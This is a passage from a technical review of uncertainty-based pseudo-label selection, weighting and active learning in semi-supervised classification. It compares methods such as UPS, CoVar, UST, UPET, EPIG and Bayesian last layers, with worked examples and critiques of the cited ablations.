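The evidence for CSA therefore comes from its experiments. Adding the t-test to optimal transport improved accuracy on all nine datasets of measurements. Seven of the gains were below two percentage points, similar to the spread between runs. The other two were larger. Accuracy rose from 81.03% to 86.31% on a set of handwritten digits and from 90.43% to 94.79% on Analcatdata, an economic dataset. Filtering by the variance across models, which resembles the UPS criterion, did worse than no filter on three of the nine datasets. On Analcatdata, the choice of classifier mattered as much as the filter. A small neural network trained only on the labeled examples reached 96.17%, compared with 96.60% for CSA in the main comparison.

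On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 labels, CSA reached 92.38%, UPS 91.86% and optimal transport without any uncertainty filter 91.44%, with spreads of 0.7 to 1.2 points. On CIFAR-100, UPS was ahead with 4,000 labels and CSA with 10,000. Nguyen and colleagues probably copied their CIFAR-10 accuracies for UPS, plain pseudo-labeling and supervised training from the ablation by Rizve and colleagues instead of running the methods again on the same labeled images, because the numbers match to the second decimal. These results do not show which of the three selection rules is best.

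### Sets of labels with a guarantee

Conformal prediction replaces a raw threshold with one that has a known error rate. It turns a classifier's scores into a set of classes that contains the true class with a chosen probability, such as 90%. It sets the cutoff using labeled examples held back from training, so that enough of their true classes fall inside the sets. For a 90% guarantee, the sets must contain the true class for 90 of 99 held-back examples, or for all nine if there are only nine. The guarantee applies to new examples from the same distribution, even if the classifier is poorly calibrated.

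Moezzi (2023), in *An Uncertainty-Aware Pseudo-Label Selection Framework using Regularized Conformal Prediction*, adds such sets to UPS. For ordinary classification, though, the pseudo-label is the highest-scoring class in the set, which is the class UPS would have chosen unless the set is empty. The UPS thresholds on confidence and standard deviation still determine which labels to keep. The algorithm also calibrates on the labeled and pseudo-labeled examples that the network trained on, which violates the condition that the guarantee requires. Moezzi expects less noisy training data but reports no experiments.

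Lienen, Demir and Hüllermeier (2022), in *Conformal Credal Self-Supervised Learning*, use conformal prediction to build the training targets. Each pseudo-label is a credal set, meaning a set of probability distributions over the classes, such as all those that give "cat" a probability of at least 0.8. The network can then learn from an uncertain example without treating one distribution as the truth. Lienen and colleagues report excellent calibration of these targets and competitive accuracy on several image benchmarks.

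Conformal sets describe uncertainty over classes, while the network's parameters stay fixed. The 90% is an average over random draws of examples and is not guaranteed for a selected subset. Suppose the sets miss the true class for 100 of 1,000 images, and a method trains only on the 400 images whose set contains a single class. If all the misses are among those 400, a quarter of the pseudo-labels are wrong. The guarantee also requires labeled data for calibration, which is scarce in semi-supervised learning.

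### Selecting with a single network

UPS restarts its network, which may account for some of its success, but the ablation never removes the restarts and so doesn't show how much they contribute. In *Curriculum Labeling*, Cascante-Bonilla, Tan and colleagues (2021) attribute the strong results of their pseudo-labeling method to curriculum learning, which starts with easier examples and adds harder ones later, and to resetting the network's parameters before each round so that the network does not drift as its training labels change. Their method selects pseudo-labels without estimating parameter uncertainty. With 4,000 CIFAR-10 labels, its error was 5.09%, compared with 4.86% to 6.42% for UPS, depending on the architecture. It also reached 68.87% accuracy on ImageNet with 10% of the labels, and they found it more resilient than consistency methods when the unlabeled set contained images from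 outside the training distribution.

Liu, He and Liu (2026), in *CoVar*, also work with a single network, but use the whole predicted distribution. The "variance" in their method is the spread among the probabilities of the classes that were not chosen, within one prediction. To derive the criterion, they compare the prediction with an idealized target that divides the probability left over from the top class equally among the others. Expanding the cross-entropy to second order around the average of those leftover probabilities cancels the linear terms, because deviations from an average sum to zero, and leaves a variance term. Apart from a term that depends only on the confidence, the score is

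$$-\log p+\frac{(K-1)^2}{2(1-p)}\,v,$$

where $p$ is the top probability, $K$ the number of classes and $v$ the variance of the other $K-1$ probabilities. A lower score means a more reliable pseudo-label.

Suppose two predictions over ten classes both have a confidence of 0.90. If the first spreads the remaining 0.10 evenly, $v$ is zero and the score is 0.11. If the second puts all of it on one rival class, the score rises to 0.51. A confidence threshold treats the two predictions alike. Entropy ranks them in the opposite order, at 0.54 nats for the first and 0.33 for the second, although Liu and colleagues say their derivation starts from entropy minimization. The criterion thus assumes that a strong rival class is a warning sign. With two classes, $v$ is always zero and the score reduces to confidence.

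The best evidence for this assumption comes from image segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel. Liu and colleagues measured the overlap between predicted and true regions, averaged over classes. The overlap was 78.9% when they trained on the pixels that CoVar accepted and that had a confidence of at least 0.95. It rose to 79.8% when they added the pixels that CoVar accepted at lower confidence, and fell to 77.2% when they instead added the pixels that CoVar rejected despite a confidence of at least 0.95. So at least on this dataset, the spread over rival classes identified bad labels that a confidence threshold would have kept.

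CoVar splits each batch into a reliable and an unreliable group, instead of applying a fixed cutoff to the score, and reduces the weight of pixels or images that lie far from the reliable group. This adds about 24% to training time. With DINOv2, a pretrained vision model, and a quarter of the images labeled, adding CoVar to the same pipeline still raised the overlap from 88.8% to 89.9%. On CIFAR-10 with four labels per class, the error was 4.81%, against 5.89% for the method that CoVar extends and 4.90% for the best competitor. The 0.09-point lead over the best competitor is well within the 0.29-point spread between runs. The comparison does not include UPS or any other method that samples parameters, and the score does not depend on whether a second network would agree. If one network mistakes an unfamiliar animal for a dog with a confidence of 0.97 and spreads the remaining probability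 evenly over the other classes, CoVar gives the label a high reliability score.

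## Choosing between easy and hard examples

UPS keeps the examples on which sampled networks agree. Active learning, in which a model picks examples for people to label, uses the same kind of score to find examples on which the networks disagree. In 2011, Houlsby and colleagues proposed labeling the examples with the highest mutual information, an approach they called Bayesian active learning by disagreement (BALD). In 2017, Gal and colleagues estimated this score for deep image classifiers with Monte Carlo dropout and, according to Mukherjee and Awadallah, found that choosing images by this score worked better than choosing them by entropy.

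Whether to choose easy or hard examples depends on who supplies the label. In the four-network example, three networks assign the disputed image to class A and the fourth assigns it to class B. A person's label can support either prediction. If the model supplies the label, it is always A, so the fourth network always loses weight, even on the one in five such images that show B according to the networks' average prediction.

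A high score also means that the pseudo-label is doubtful, because mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of the averaged prediction. With two classes, a score of 0.32 nats implies an averaged confidence of at most about 0.90, so at least about one in ten such pseudo-labels is wrong even if the networks represent the posterior well. A low score does not mean that the pseudo-label is reliable. The ambiguous image in the same example scores zero, but its pseudo-label is as doubtful as that of the disputed image.

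Mukherjee and Awadallah point out that a student gains little from examples that its teacher already labels with confidence, which is a reason to use hard examples in self-training, but that the teacher is more likely to mislabel hard examples. They built a method that can favor either easy or hard examples and compared the two.

### Uncertainty-aware self-training

Their method, uncertainty-aware self-training (UST), classifies texts with BERT, a language model pretrained on a large body of text. They continue the pretraining on the unlabeled texts of the task, without using labels, and then fit the model to the few labeled texts. Each round of self-training has five steps:

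1. Draw a random subset of the unlabeled texts and run each one through the teacher $T$ times with dropout switched on.
2. Let each pass vote for its most probable class, and take the class with the most votes as the pseudo-label.
3. Compute the mutual information score $I(x)$ of each text from the $T$ sets of probabilities.
4. Group the texts by pseudo-label and draw equal numbers from each group, with probabilities that depend on the score.
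5. Train the student on the drawn texts, and use it as the teacher in the next round.

Step 4 has an easy version and a hard version. Within a group, the probability of drawing a text is proportional to

$$1-I(x)\quad\text{(easy)}\qquad\text{or}\qquad I(x)\quad\text{(hard)}.$$

In step 5, the loss for a text with pseudo-label $\hat y$ is

$$-\log p(\hat y\mid x)\cdot\log\frac{1}{\mathrm{Var}(x)},$$

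where $\mathrm{Var}(x)$ is the total variance of the teacher's prediction, including the part due to noise. A variance of 0.001 gives a weight of 6.9, a variance of 0.01 gives 4.6 and a variance of 0.1 gives 2.3. The student therefore pays more for contradicting a pseudo-label on which the passes agree. Without the noise term, the weight would grow without limit as the passes came to agree exactly. The loss also works against the hard version of step 4, since it reduces the influence of the disputed texts that the sampling has just favored.

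UST continues from the teacher's weights, whereas UPS restarts its network in every round. UST's accuracy rose quickly at first and leveled off after 15 to 20 rounds, but some models drifted if training continued, so Mukherjee and Awadallah used a labeled validation set to decide when to stop.

The easy rule only mildly favors texts with low scores. It gives texts with scores of 0.02 and 0.30 sampling weights of 0.98 and 0.70, so the more disputed text is still 71% as likely to be drawn as the other. If half the texts in a group score 0.02 and half score 0.30, uniform sampling would take 50% of its texts from the disputed half, the easy rule 42%, and the hard rule 94%. With two classes the score cannot exceed 0.69 nats, so even the most disputed text keeps a weight of 0.31. With three or more classes the score can exceed 1 nat, and the easy rule's weights must then be floored at zero to avoid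 negative probabilities.

### What the ablations show

Mukherjee and Awadallah tested UST on three sets of positive and negative reviews (SST-2, IMDB and Elec) and two sets of texts labeled by topic (AG News and DBpedia). They used 30 labeled texts per class for training and another 30 per class for validation, and repeated each experiment five times. BERT trained on the labeled texts alone averaged 80.85% accuracy. Ordinary self-training, which samples the unlabeled texts uniformly, reached 87.34%. UDA, a consistency method that trains on paraphrases made by translating a text into another language and back, reached 89.06%, although memory limits forced them to use shorter texts and smaller batches than its inventors used. UST reached 91.00% with easy sampling and 90.02% with hard sampling. Training on the full labeled datasets gave 93.73%.

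UST also varied less from run to run. Across the five datasets, the standard deviation averaged 0.57 points for UST with easy sampling, 1.62 for UDA and 3.26 for ordinary self-training. More than half of UST's average gain over ordinary self-training came from IMDB, where ordinary self-training reached 78.97% with a standard deviation of 8.52 points. On the other four datasets the gain averaged 2.0 points.

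The ablation gives these average accuracies:

| Version | Easy sampling | Hard sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 91.00% | 90.02% |
| Without class-wise random sampling | 89.78% | 88.27% |
| Without the variance-weighted loss | 89.96% | 89.57% |

Easy sampling did better than hard sampling on all five datasets, but the gap was only 0.01 points on DBpedia and 0.17 on SST-2, and over half of the combined gap came from AG News. Surprisingly, hard sampling beat uniform sampling by 2.7 points, although it favors the texts with the least reliable pseudo-labels. Class balance and the weighted loss probably explain much of this. The ablation has no version that samples uniformly but keeps these two components, so it doesn't isolate the effect of easy or hard sampling.

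Without class-wise sampling, the method no longer selects at random but takes the texts with the lowest or highest scores, which widens the gap between choosing easy and hard texts. On SST-2, the hardest texts gave 80.45%, worse than the 84.81% of uniform self-training, and the easiest gave 87.33%. On IMDB, the hardest texts did better, with 89.28% against 87.22% for the easiest. Mukherjee and Awadallah conclude that hard examples often bring noisy pseudo-labels in self-training. The averages support this, but the effect is small and varies by dataset.

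### Combining the score with confidence

Easy sampling by mutual information treats the ambiguous image as perfectly safe. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty-aware Parameter-Efficient Self-training for Semi-supervised Language Understanding*, address this by mixing the score with confidence. Their method, UPET, draws unlabeled texts with probabilities proportional to

$$\alpha\,\bar p_{\hat c}+(1-\alpha)\,\bigl(1-I(x)\bigr),$$

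where $\bar p_{\hat c}$ is the averaged probability of the pseudo-label over the dropout passes and $\alpha$ sets the balance. With $\alpha=0.4$, an example with confidence 0.99 and no disagreement gets a weight of 0.996. The ambiguous image gets 0.92 and the disputed image 0.73. The ranking is sensible, but the rule is again a mild one, and it draws the ambiguous image almost as often as the near-certain one.

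UPET also reduces the computation that self-training needs. It trains all 355 million parameters of the teacher, RoBERTa-large (a successor of BERT), but only a small part of the student's parameters or a few added ones. In one pair of runs, training the whole student took 11.0 hours and gave an average score of 77.6%, while training 14 million parameters took 4.0 hours and gave 77.2%.

With 16 labels per class on seven language tasks, the best version of UPET averaged 78.2%, compared with 74.6% for ordinary self-training with the same kind of prompt. Removing the sampling rule lowered the result to 76.0%. Sampling by confidence alone gave 76.8% and by mutual information alone 77.2%, so combining them worked better than using either alone. These differences are small compared with the standard deviations on single tasks, which ranged from 1.4 to 3.3 points, and we can't tell from this experiment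 which of the two signals matters more. Wang and colleagues describe the best $\alpha$ as about 0.2, but their results peak at 0.4.

They also ran UST, which averaged 72.1%, only 0.9 points above ordinary self-training with the same kind of classifier. UST did better on AG News (89.3% against 86.4%) and worse on SST-2 (84.0% against 87.9%). This test used a larger model and fewer labels than the original one, so the two results do not conflict, but UST's advantage seems to depend on the setting.

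UPET also uses the hard examples it leaves out, by training the student to place rejected texts far from an accepted text with the same pseudo-label in its feature space. Removing this step lowered performance by 1.6 points. The step relies on rejected pseudo-labels being mostly wrong. But a mild sampling rule leaves out many texts by chance, so some of them must belong to the class, and the student learns to separate texts that it should keep together.

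### Asking people about the doubtful examples

If some money for labeling remains, a system can send uncertain examples to people and pseudo-label the certain ones. Bickford Smith, Foster and Rainforth (2024), in *Making Better Use of Unlabelled Data in Bayesian Active Learning*, list versions of this approach from 2003, 2005 and 2009 that divide the examples by the model's confidence. People correct the mistakes that a self-training loop cannot find, and pseudo-labels make use of the easy examples that would waste people's time.

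The four-network example shows that a single score is not ideal for choosing both human labels and pseudo-labels. Entropy is the same for the ambiguous and the disputed image, so a system that uses it asks people about both, although only the disputed one is worth asking about. With mutual information, the system asks only about the disputed image, but it may then pseudo-label the ambiguous one. It would make more sense to choose the human labels by mutual information and the pseudo-labels by averaged confidence, and to leave the ambiguous image unlabeled. One of the baselines in *A Confidence-based Acquisition Model for Self-supervised Active Learning and Label Correction* (2023) uses epistemic uncertainty both to select what people annotate and to judge how far to trust the model's own labels.

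In *Rethinking deep active learning*, Siméoni, Budnik and colleagues (2019) tested a version of the combined system called CEAL. In each cycle, people label the images with the highest entropy, and the model pseudo-labels those whose entropy is below a threshold. The pseudo-labels did not help. On CIFAR-10, CEAL reached 86.31% accuracy with 5,000 human labels and 48.14% with 500, compared with 86.49% and 49.73% for entropy selection without pseudo-labels. Siméoni and colleagues suggest that CEAL does poorly because it keeps the same pseudo-labels throughout a cycle, so the network cannot revise them as it improves.

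They replaced this step with label propagation, which links each image to its nearest neighbors in the network's feature space and spreads the human labels along the links. The method recomputes the pseudo-labels after every pass over the data and uses all of them, drawing those with low entropy more often. With entropy selection and 5,000 labels, it raised accuracy to 90.42%. With 500 labels and unsupervised pretraining, accuracy was 60.71%. Training on the unlabeled images affected accuracy far more here than the method for choosing which images people labeled.

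### Whether selection still beats random choice

The gains from pseudo-labels raise a problem for active learning. If a model already learns from the unlabeled pool, it may know most of what the hard examples would have taught it, and choosing human labels at random may do just as well. Siméoni and colleagues compared random selection with several rules, including entropy but not mutual information. The table gives accuracy after the last cycle:

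| Dataset and number of human labels | Labels only: random | Labels only: entropy | With unlabeled data: random | With unlabeled data: entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 50 | 76.81% | 72.88% | 95.20% | 83.42% |
| SVHN (house numbers), 500 | 75.78% | 68.04% | 91.44% | 55.42% |
| CIFAR-10, 500 | 50.94% | 49.73% | 64.35% | 60.71% |
| CIFAR-10, 5,000 | 84.10% | 86.49% | 87.23% | 90.42% |
| CIFAR-100, 5,000 | 51.43% | 50.83% | 53.58% | 52.20% |

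Entropy selection beat random selection only on CIFAR-10 with 5,000 labels. On SVHN it did so badly that adding the unlabeled data made the network worse. A plausible reason is that label propagation spreads each human label to similar images, so it needs labeled examples that are typical of their class, whereas entropy picks atypical ones. The selection rules often perform similarly, partly because they lead to similar pseudo-labels. After one cycle on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 labels per cycle, any two rules led to the same pseudo-label for about 80% of the images, and the images where they differed had lower weights in training.

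*Parting with Illusions about Deep Active Learning* (Mittal, Tatarchenko et al., 2019) tested several rules for choosing which images to label, including one based on parameter uncertainty. That rule trains five networks and scores each image by the share of them that disagree with the most common prediction, so if three of the five predict "cat", the score is 0.4. When the networks also learned from unlabeled images, using UDA, none of the rules beat random selection with 250 labels added per cycle on CIFAR-10 or 500 on CIFAR-100, and some did considerably worse. With 5,000 starting labels on CIFAR-10, the best rule beat random selection by 0.7 points. This rule, which trains an extra module to predict the loss on each image, struggled to match random selection on CIFAR-100.

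Unlabeled data gave much larger gains than active learning. With 5,000 randomly chosen labels, the semi-supervised network almost matched the accuracy that active learning alone reached with 20,000 chosen labels. Distorting the training images reduced the differences between selection rules even without unlabeled images. On CIFAR-10, the best rule beat random selection by 3.2 points without distortions, but all the rules were within 0.4 points of one another with them. Mittal and colleagues speculate that selection biases the labeled set so that it no longer resembles the test data.

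In *Navigating the Pitfalls of Active Learning Evaluation*, Lüth, Bungert and colleagues (2023) tested mutual information, estimated with dropout before the last layer. They used five image datasets and compared ordinary training, self-supervised pretraining and FixMatch, tuning the training settings for each. Active learning had a smaller advantage over random selection with pretraining or FixMatch than with ordinary training. Mutual information sometimes did worse than random selection, for example with pretrained networks on CIFAR-100 and on MIO-TCD, a collection of traffic-camera images.

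Labeling fewer images per cycle fixed the failure on CIFAR-100, raising mutual information to the level of random selection. The method scores each image separately, so a large batch may contain many near-copies of an image that plausible parameter settings classify differently, when labeling one would have been enough. On ISIC-2019, a set of skin photographs in which some classes are much rarer than others, mutual information did best at every batch size tested. In general, active learning helped most on such unbalanced datasets, where a random sample contains few examples of the rare classes.

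Lüth and colleagues argue that semi-supervised learning does not make active learning redundant. They found that FixMatch helped considerably only on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the kind of data it was developed on, and that active learning did best in the settings where FixMatch did not help. But FixMatch took about 80 times as long to train as an ordinary network, so they ran it only with the two smaller label budgets, and they concede that the short training schedule and small network may have limited its performance.

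### Scoring a label by its effect on predictions

Mutual information may also be the wrong target for active learning, because it measures what a label would reveal about the parameters, while a network's user cares about its predictions. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of modeling an unknown smooth function that someone needs to predict only between 0 and 1. As someone observes the function at more and more points far outside that interval, the information gained about the function grows without limit, while the information gained about its values between 0 and 1 shrinks to zero.

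Their alternative, the expected predictive information gain (EPIG), draws a random input $x_*$ of the kind the model will face and asks how much the candidate's label $y$ would reveal about the label $y_*$ of that input:

$$\mathrm{EPIG}(x)=\mathbb E_{x_*}\bigl[I(y;y_*\mid x,x_*)\bigr].$$

Suppose the plausible networks differ in how they label scanned documents and, independently, in how they label photographs of animals, with two equally likely possibilities for each. The task involves only animals. Labeling a certain document would settle the first difference, for a mutual information of 0.69 nats. Labeling a certain animal photograph would identify the correct possibility for the second 90% of the time, for 0.37 nats. BALD therefore selects the document. EPIG gives the document a score of zero and the photograph 0.37, because only the photograph's label helps predict the labels of other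 animals.

EPIG never exceeds the mutual information score, because information about the predictions has to come through the parameters. It requires a sample of the inputs on which predictions matter. When nothing better is available, Bickford Smith and colleagues draw these inputs from the unlabeled pool. In an experiment with BALD, they found that the network's accuracy fell as the pool grew, because larger pools contain more unusual inputs and BALD tends to pick them.

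Bickford Smith, Foster and Rainforth tested both scores on networks whose main part was pretrained on unlabeled images and then frozen, so that only a small prediction head had uncertain parameters. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and dSprites (a set of simple drawn shapes), this gave better predictions than training on labels alone. EPIG consistently beat random selection, but BALD did not. On MNIST, BALD was convincingly better than random selection for only two of four combinations of pretrained network and prediction head. Both scores gave especially large gains when the pool contained many images from irrelevant classes. Freezing most of the network also cut the time for one cycle on CIFAR-10 from about 42 minutes to 29 seconds.

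Bickford Smith and colleagues partly attribute the earlier disappointing results to the use of curated datasets in most studies. Almost every image in these datasets is worth labeling, so random selection looks better than it would on messy data. They also cite text classification studies in which BALD did well with semi-supervised models, although one text study found that no selection rule beat random choice with a pretrained model. Their own networks use unlabeled images only for pretraining, not as pseudo-labeled examples, so the results support using EPIG to choose which images people label but don't show how it would behave in self-training.

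Later work has not changed this picture much. *Active Learning with Task-Driven Representations for Messy Pools* (2025) again says that many selection rules no longer reliably beat random choice when the model is semi-supervised, and names EPIG as an exception. *The Role of Active Learning in Modern Machine Learning* (2025) first finds the best combination of data augmentation and semi-supervised learning for each dataset using randomly chosen labels, then tests whether active learning adds anything. The rules it compares include entropy and several that seek varied examples, but not mutual information or EPIG.

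Random selection is a noisy baseline. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026) cites a survey in which the reported performance of random selection differed by up to 13% between studies that used the same dataset and settings, and recommends repeating the random baseline several times in every comparison. Mittal and colleagues averaged over only three runs, or two for ensembles, so their 0.7-point gain on CIFAR-10 is weak evidence for active learning. The large losses that Siméoni and colleagues found on SVHN are harder to attribute to chance.

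## Averaging and weighting instead of discarding

Filters and sampling rules determine which pseudo-labels the student trains on. The posterior can also change the pseudo-label itself or its weight in training. In the four-network example, a student that copies one of the three agreeing networks learns to assign the disputed image to class A with near certainty. If the target is the average of all four networks' predictions, the student's loss is lowest when it gives class A a probability of 0.80. The image stays in the training set, and the student's prediction reflects the disagreement.

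### A Bayesian last layer

Loh and colleagues add this kind of averaging to existing methods, using the variational last layer described earlier. They sample 50 versions of that layer and average their class probabilities for a weakly altered copy of each unlabeled image to get a pseudo-label. To decide whether to accept the label, they use the variance of the chosen class's probability across the 50 versions instead of confidence. They then train on a heavily distorted copy, as in FixMatch.

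The method therefore still discards some images. It accepts a preset share of each batch, choosing the images with the lowest variance. Over the first ten passes through the data, this share rises from 10% to 75% on CIFAR-100 and from 10% to 95% on CIFAR-10. A relative limit makes sense because the variance shrinks during training, so a fixed limit would gradually stop filtering. But the share does not depend on how accurate the network is. If 60% of the pseudo-labels in a CIFAR-100 batch are right and the method accepts 75% of the batch, at least a fifth of the accepted labels are wrong, however well the variance ranks them.

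The table gives test accuracy for FixMatch and UDA, each with and without the Bayesian layer:

| Dataset and labels | FixMatch | FixMatch, Bayesian layer | UDA | UDA, Bayesian layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 250 | 94.2% | 95.0% | 94.3% | 95.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 2,500 | 95.7% | 95.7% | 95.7% | 95.8% |
| CIFAR-100, 400 | 56.4% | 59.0% | 44.0% | 59.7% |
| CIFAR-100, 4,000 | 74.2% | 74.8% | 72.9% | 75.3% |
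| CIFAR-100, 10,000 | 78.1% | 78.1% | 77.3% | 78.3% |

The gains are largest when labels are scarce and almost disappear when there are many, as we would expect if they come from uncertainty about the parameters. The supplement to the journal version, *Mitigating Confirmation Bias in Semi-supervised Learning via Efficient Bayesian Model Averaging* (2023), reports results on CIFAR-100 with one label per class, where FixMatch reached 16.0% accuracy, UDA 8.2% and UDA with the Bayesian layer 35.2%.

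Loh and colleagues put the extra training time at 2 to 5%. The run times in the journal version match this for CIFAR-100, but on CIFAR-10 the overhead was between 8% and 23%, probably because the CIFAR-10 network is much smaller, so 50 passes through the last layer make up a larger part of the computation.

### Which change produced the gain

The gain of 15.7 points for UDA with 400 labels does not come from the Bayesian layer alone. UDA uses all the class probabilities as its target, but first sharpens them by raising each to the power $1/t$ and rescaling. With UDA's usual $t=0.4$, probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 become 0.84, 0.15 and 0.01. Loh and colleagues set $t$ to 0.9 in their version, which gives about 0.63, 0.29 and 0.09. Their ablation on CIFAR-100 adds the changes one at a time:

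| Version | Accuracy, 400 labels | Calibration error, 400 labels | Accuracy, 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| UDA | 44.0% | 49.1% | 72.9% |
| Averaged predictions | 48.3% | 41.8% | 73.0% |
| Averaged predictions, softer labels | 54.2% | 36.8% | 74.5% |
| Averaged predictions, softer labels, selection by variance | 59.7% | 32.7% | 75.3% |

Averaging adds 4.3 points with 400 labels and almost nothing with 4,000. Part of the 4.3 points may come from a different confidence threshold, because the method in the second row accepts labels above 0.95, while the paper lists UDA's own threshold as 0.8.

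How much each of the other two changes contributes depends on the order in which we add them. With selection by variance but the original sharpening, accuracy was 57.9%. If we add selection by variance first, it therefore contributes 9.6 points and softer labels only 1.8. Selection by variance helps in either order, but as in the tests of UPS, the two selection rules accept different numbers of labels, which may explain part of the gain.

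The ablation also lacks a version of UDA with softer labels and no Bayesian layer. The journal version has something close to it, a basic setup without sharpening or selection. It reached 53.5% with 400 labels and 74.0% with 4,000, both higher than UDA. Adding the averaged predictions raised these figures to only 54.6% and 74.9%. So with 400 labels, UDA's sharpening and threshold lowered accuracy, and removing them recovers about 9.5 points of the full method's 15.7-point lead over UDA. A fairer estimate of the Bayesian layer's contribution is 3 to 6 points, since the full method is 3.3 points ahead of FixMatch and 6.2 ahead of the basic setup.

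The number of sampled layers matters too. Two samples gave 50.0%, five gave 58.1%, ten gave 58.5% and fifty gave 59.7%. Fewer samples make both the average and the variance less precise, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

### Calibration and accuracy

Loh and colleagues attribute the gains to calibration. They varied the threshold of FixMatch on CIFAR-100 with 4,000 labels, as well as several settings of PAWS, and found that settings with lower calibration error tended to give higher accuracy. During training with 400 labels, FixMatch and UDA became more confident while their accepted pseudo-labels became less accurate, and their test accuracy eventually fell. With the Bayesian layer, the accuracy of the accepted pseudo-labels kept improving.

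However, part of this correlation is arithmetic. If a network is overconfident at every level of confidence, its expected calibration error equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. Any change that raises accuracy without changing average confidence then reduces the calibration error by the same amount, even if the change has nothing to do with calibration.

The reported numbers fit this explanation. For UDA with 400 labels, an accuracy of 44.0% and a calibration error of 49.1% imply an average confidence of about 93%. For the full Bayesian version in the main comparison, 59.7% and 31.0% imply about 91%. About 16 points of the 18-point drop in calibration error therefore come from higher accuracy, and only two from lower confidence. The improved network is still badly calibrated, since about four in ten of its predictions are wrong despite its high average confidence. For FixMatch,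 the implied confidence falls from 93% to 92%.

A physics task gives better evidence for an effect on calibration itself. Loh and colleagues classified photonic crystals, materials whose repeating structure controls light, by the size of the band of frequencies they block. With 10% of the examples labeled, the Bayesian version of UDA was 81.0% accurate, compared with 78.8% for a method like FixMatch. The calibration error fell from 9.8% to 5.2%, about twice as much as the gain in accuracy explains. On versions of CIFAR-100 with some classes much rarer than others, the Bayesian version was 3.3 to 4.8 points more accurate than FixMatch, but its calibration error remained between 32% and 50%.

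These results show that accurate semi-supervised networks tend to have low calibration errors, but not that better calibration caused the accuracy. Testing that would require changing the confidence of the pseudo-labels while holding everything else fixed.

### What the PAC-Bayes bound guarantees

Loh and colleagues also motivate the Bayesian layer with a PAC-Bayes bound. Such a bound limits the average loss, on new data, of models drawn from a distribution $q$, and holds with a chosen probability $1-\delta$ over the draw of the training data. With $N_\ell$ labeled and $N_u$ unlabeled examples, $N$ in total, their version is

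$$\mathbb E_{q}\bigl[\mathcal L(\theta)\bigr]\le\frac{-\mathrm{ELBO}}{N}-\mathbb E_q\Bigl[\frac1{N_u}\sum_{i=1}^{N_u}\log\frac{p(\hat y_i\mid x_i;\theta)}{p(y_i\mid x_i;\theta)}\Bigr]+\frac1N\log\frac1\delta+\frac{s^2}{2}.$$

$\mathcal L$ is the expected log loss on new data, $\hat y_i$ is the pseudo-label of an unlabeled example, $y_i$ is its true label, and $s$ measures how widely the loss varies under the prior. Fitting the Gaussian distribution over the last layer means maximizing the ELBO, which lowers the first term.

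The underlying theorem, from *PAC-Bayesian Theory Meets Bayesian Inference* (2016), requires the training examples to be independent draws from the data distribution. Loh and colleagues extend this assumption to the pseudo-labeled examples, and so in effect assume that pseudo-labels are distributed like true labels, which confirmation bias violates.

Without it, the bound can fail. Suppose every image shows a cat, and a model that ignores its input gives "dog" a probability of 0.99, so all the pseudo-labels are "dog". The loss on a new image is $-\log 0.01\approx4.6$. In the derivation the ELBO uses the true labels, so with enough data the first term is also about 4.6. The second term is $-\log(0.99/0.01)\approx-4.6$, and $s$ is zero because the loss is the same for every image. The bound therefore puts the loss near zero.

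The bound has other limits even if every label is correct. The term $s^2/2$ does not shrink as data accumulate, and *Improved PAC-Bayesian Bounds for Linear Regression* (2019) notes that this kind of bound does not converge. The bound covers only the last layer and treats the features below it as fixed in advance, although training fits them to the same data. It also limits the average loss of individual sampled models, which *Learning under Model Misspecification* (2019) describes as the usual target of PAC-Bayes theory, so it gives no reason to prefer averaging many predictions over using one model. The bound is a reasonable argument for maximizing the ELBO in supervised learning, but in semi-supervised learning it does not guarantee that the pseudo-labels are accurate or that the method resists confirmation bias.

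### Averaging the weights

Selecting by variance is impossible in methods that have no selection step. PAWS is one of these. It classifies an image by comparing its features with those of labeled images, in effect a vote weighted by similarity, and trains the predictions for two altered copies of every unlabeled image to match. Loh and colleagues gave PAWS a Bayesian last layer that averages the features. They also tried stochastic weight averaging (SWA) and an exponential moving average (EMA), in which a second network with averaged weights produces the pseudo-labels. The table gives test accuracy:

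| Dataset and labels | PAWS | Bayesian last layer | SWA | EMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 250 | 90.5% | 94.5% | 90.9% | 90.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 2,500 | 95.3% | 95.4% | 95.6% | 95.8% |
| CIFAR-100, 400 | 44.5% | 47.4% | 45.2% | 46.2% |
| CIFAR-100, 4,000 | 71.5% | 72.5% | 74.5% | 73.5% |
| CIFAR-100, 10,000 | 75.6% | 76.5% | 78.4% | 77.2% |

The journal version concludes that weight averaging works better than the Bayesian layer without a selection step. But its comparison leaves out the settings with 250 and 400 labels, where the Bayesian layer did better in the preprint. Averaging the weights of the whole network seems to help more once there are enough labels to train it well. On ImageNet with 10% of the labels, the gains were small, from 74.4% to 74.5% with SWA and 75.1% with EMA.

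A second network makes each pass through the data take about 18% longer. But SWA and EMA needed about a third of the training iterations to surpass the accuracy of plain PAWS, so they reduced the total training time.

Both kinds of averaging should begin only after the network has learned something. Loh and colleagues start SWA after 100 or 200 passes through the data because it gives all the collected weights equal influence. EMA reduces the influence of old weights over time, but it can still do this too slowly at the start of training. On CIFAR-100 with 4,000 labels, a constant $\gamma$ of 0.999 gave 59.2% accuracy, while raising $\gamma$ gradually from 0 to 0.996 gave 73.6%.

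Weight averaging (EMA) also works in methods with a selection step, though less well than the Bayesian layer. In FixMatch with 250 CIFAR-10 labels, EMA reached 94.8% accuracy and the Bayesian layer 95.0%. On CIFAR-100 with 400 labels, they reached 56.8% and 59.0%. Loh and colleagues attribute the gap to the variance, which only the Bayesian layer provides.

More recently, *Semi-supervised Vision Transformers at Scale* used an EMA teacher instead of FixMatch to fine-tune pretrained vision transformers, because it is more stable and more accurate. But the teacher's weights are an average of the student's, so if the student learns wrong labels, the teacher eventually makes the same mistakes. *Debiasing Calibrating and Improving Semi Supervised Learning Performance via Simple Ensemble* (Nguyen, 2024) describes this confirmation bias in EMA teachers and proposes an ensemble of small projection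 heads on top of one network. Three heads add only about 0.04 million parameters to a network with 1.5 million.

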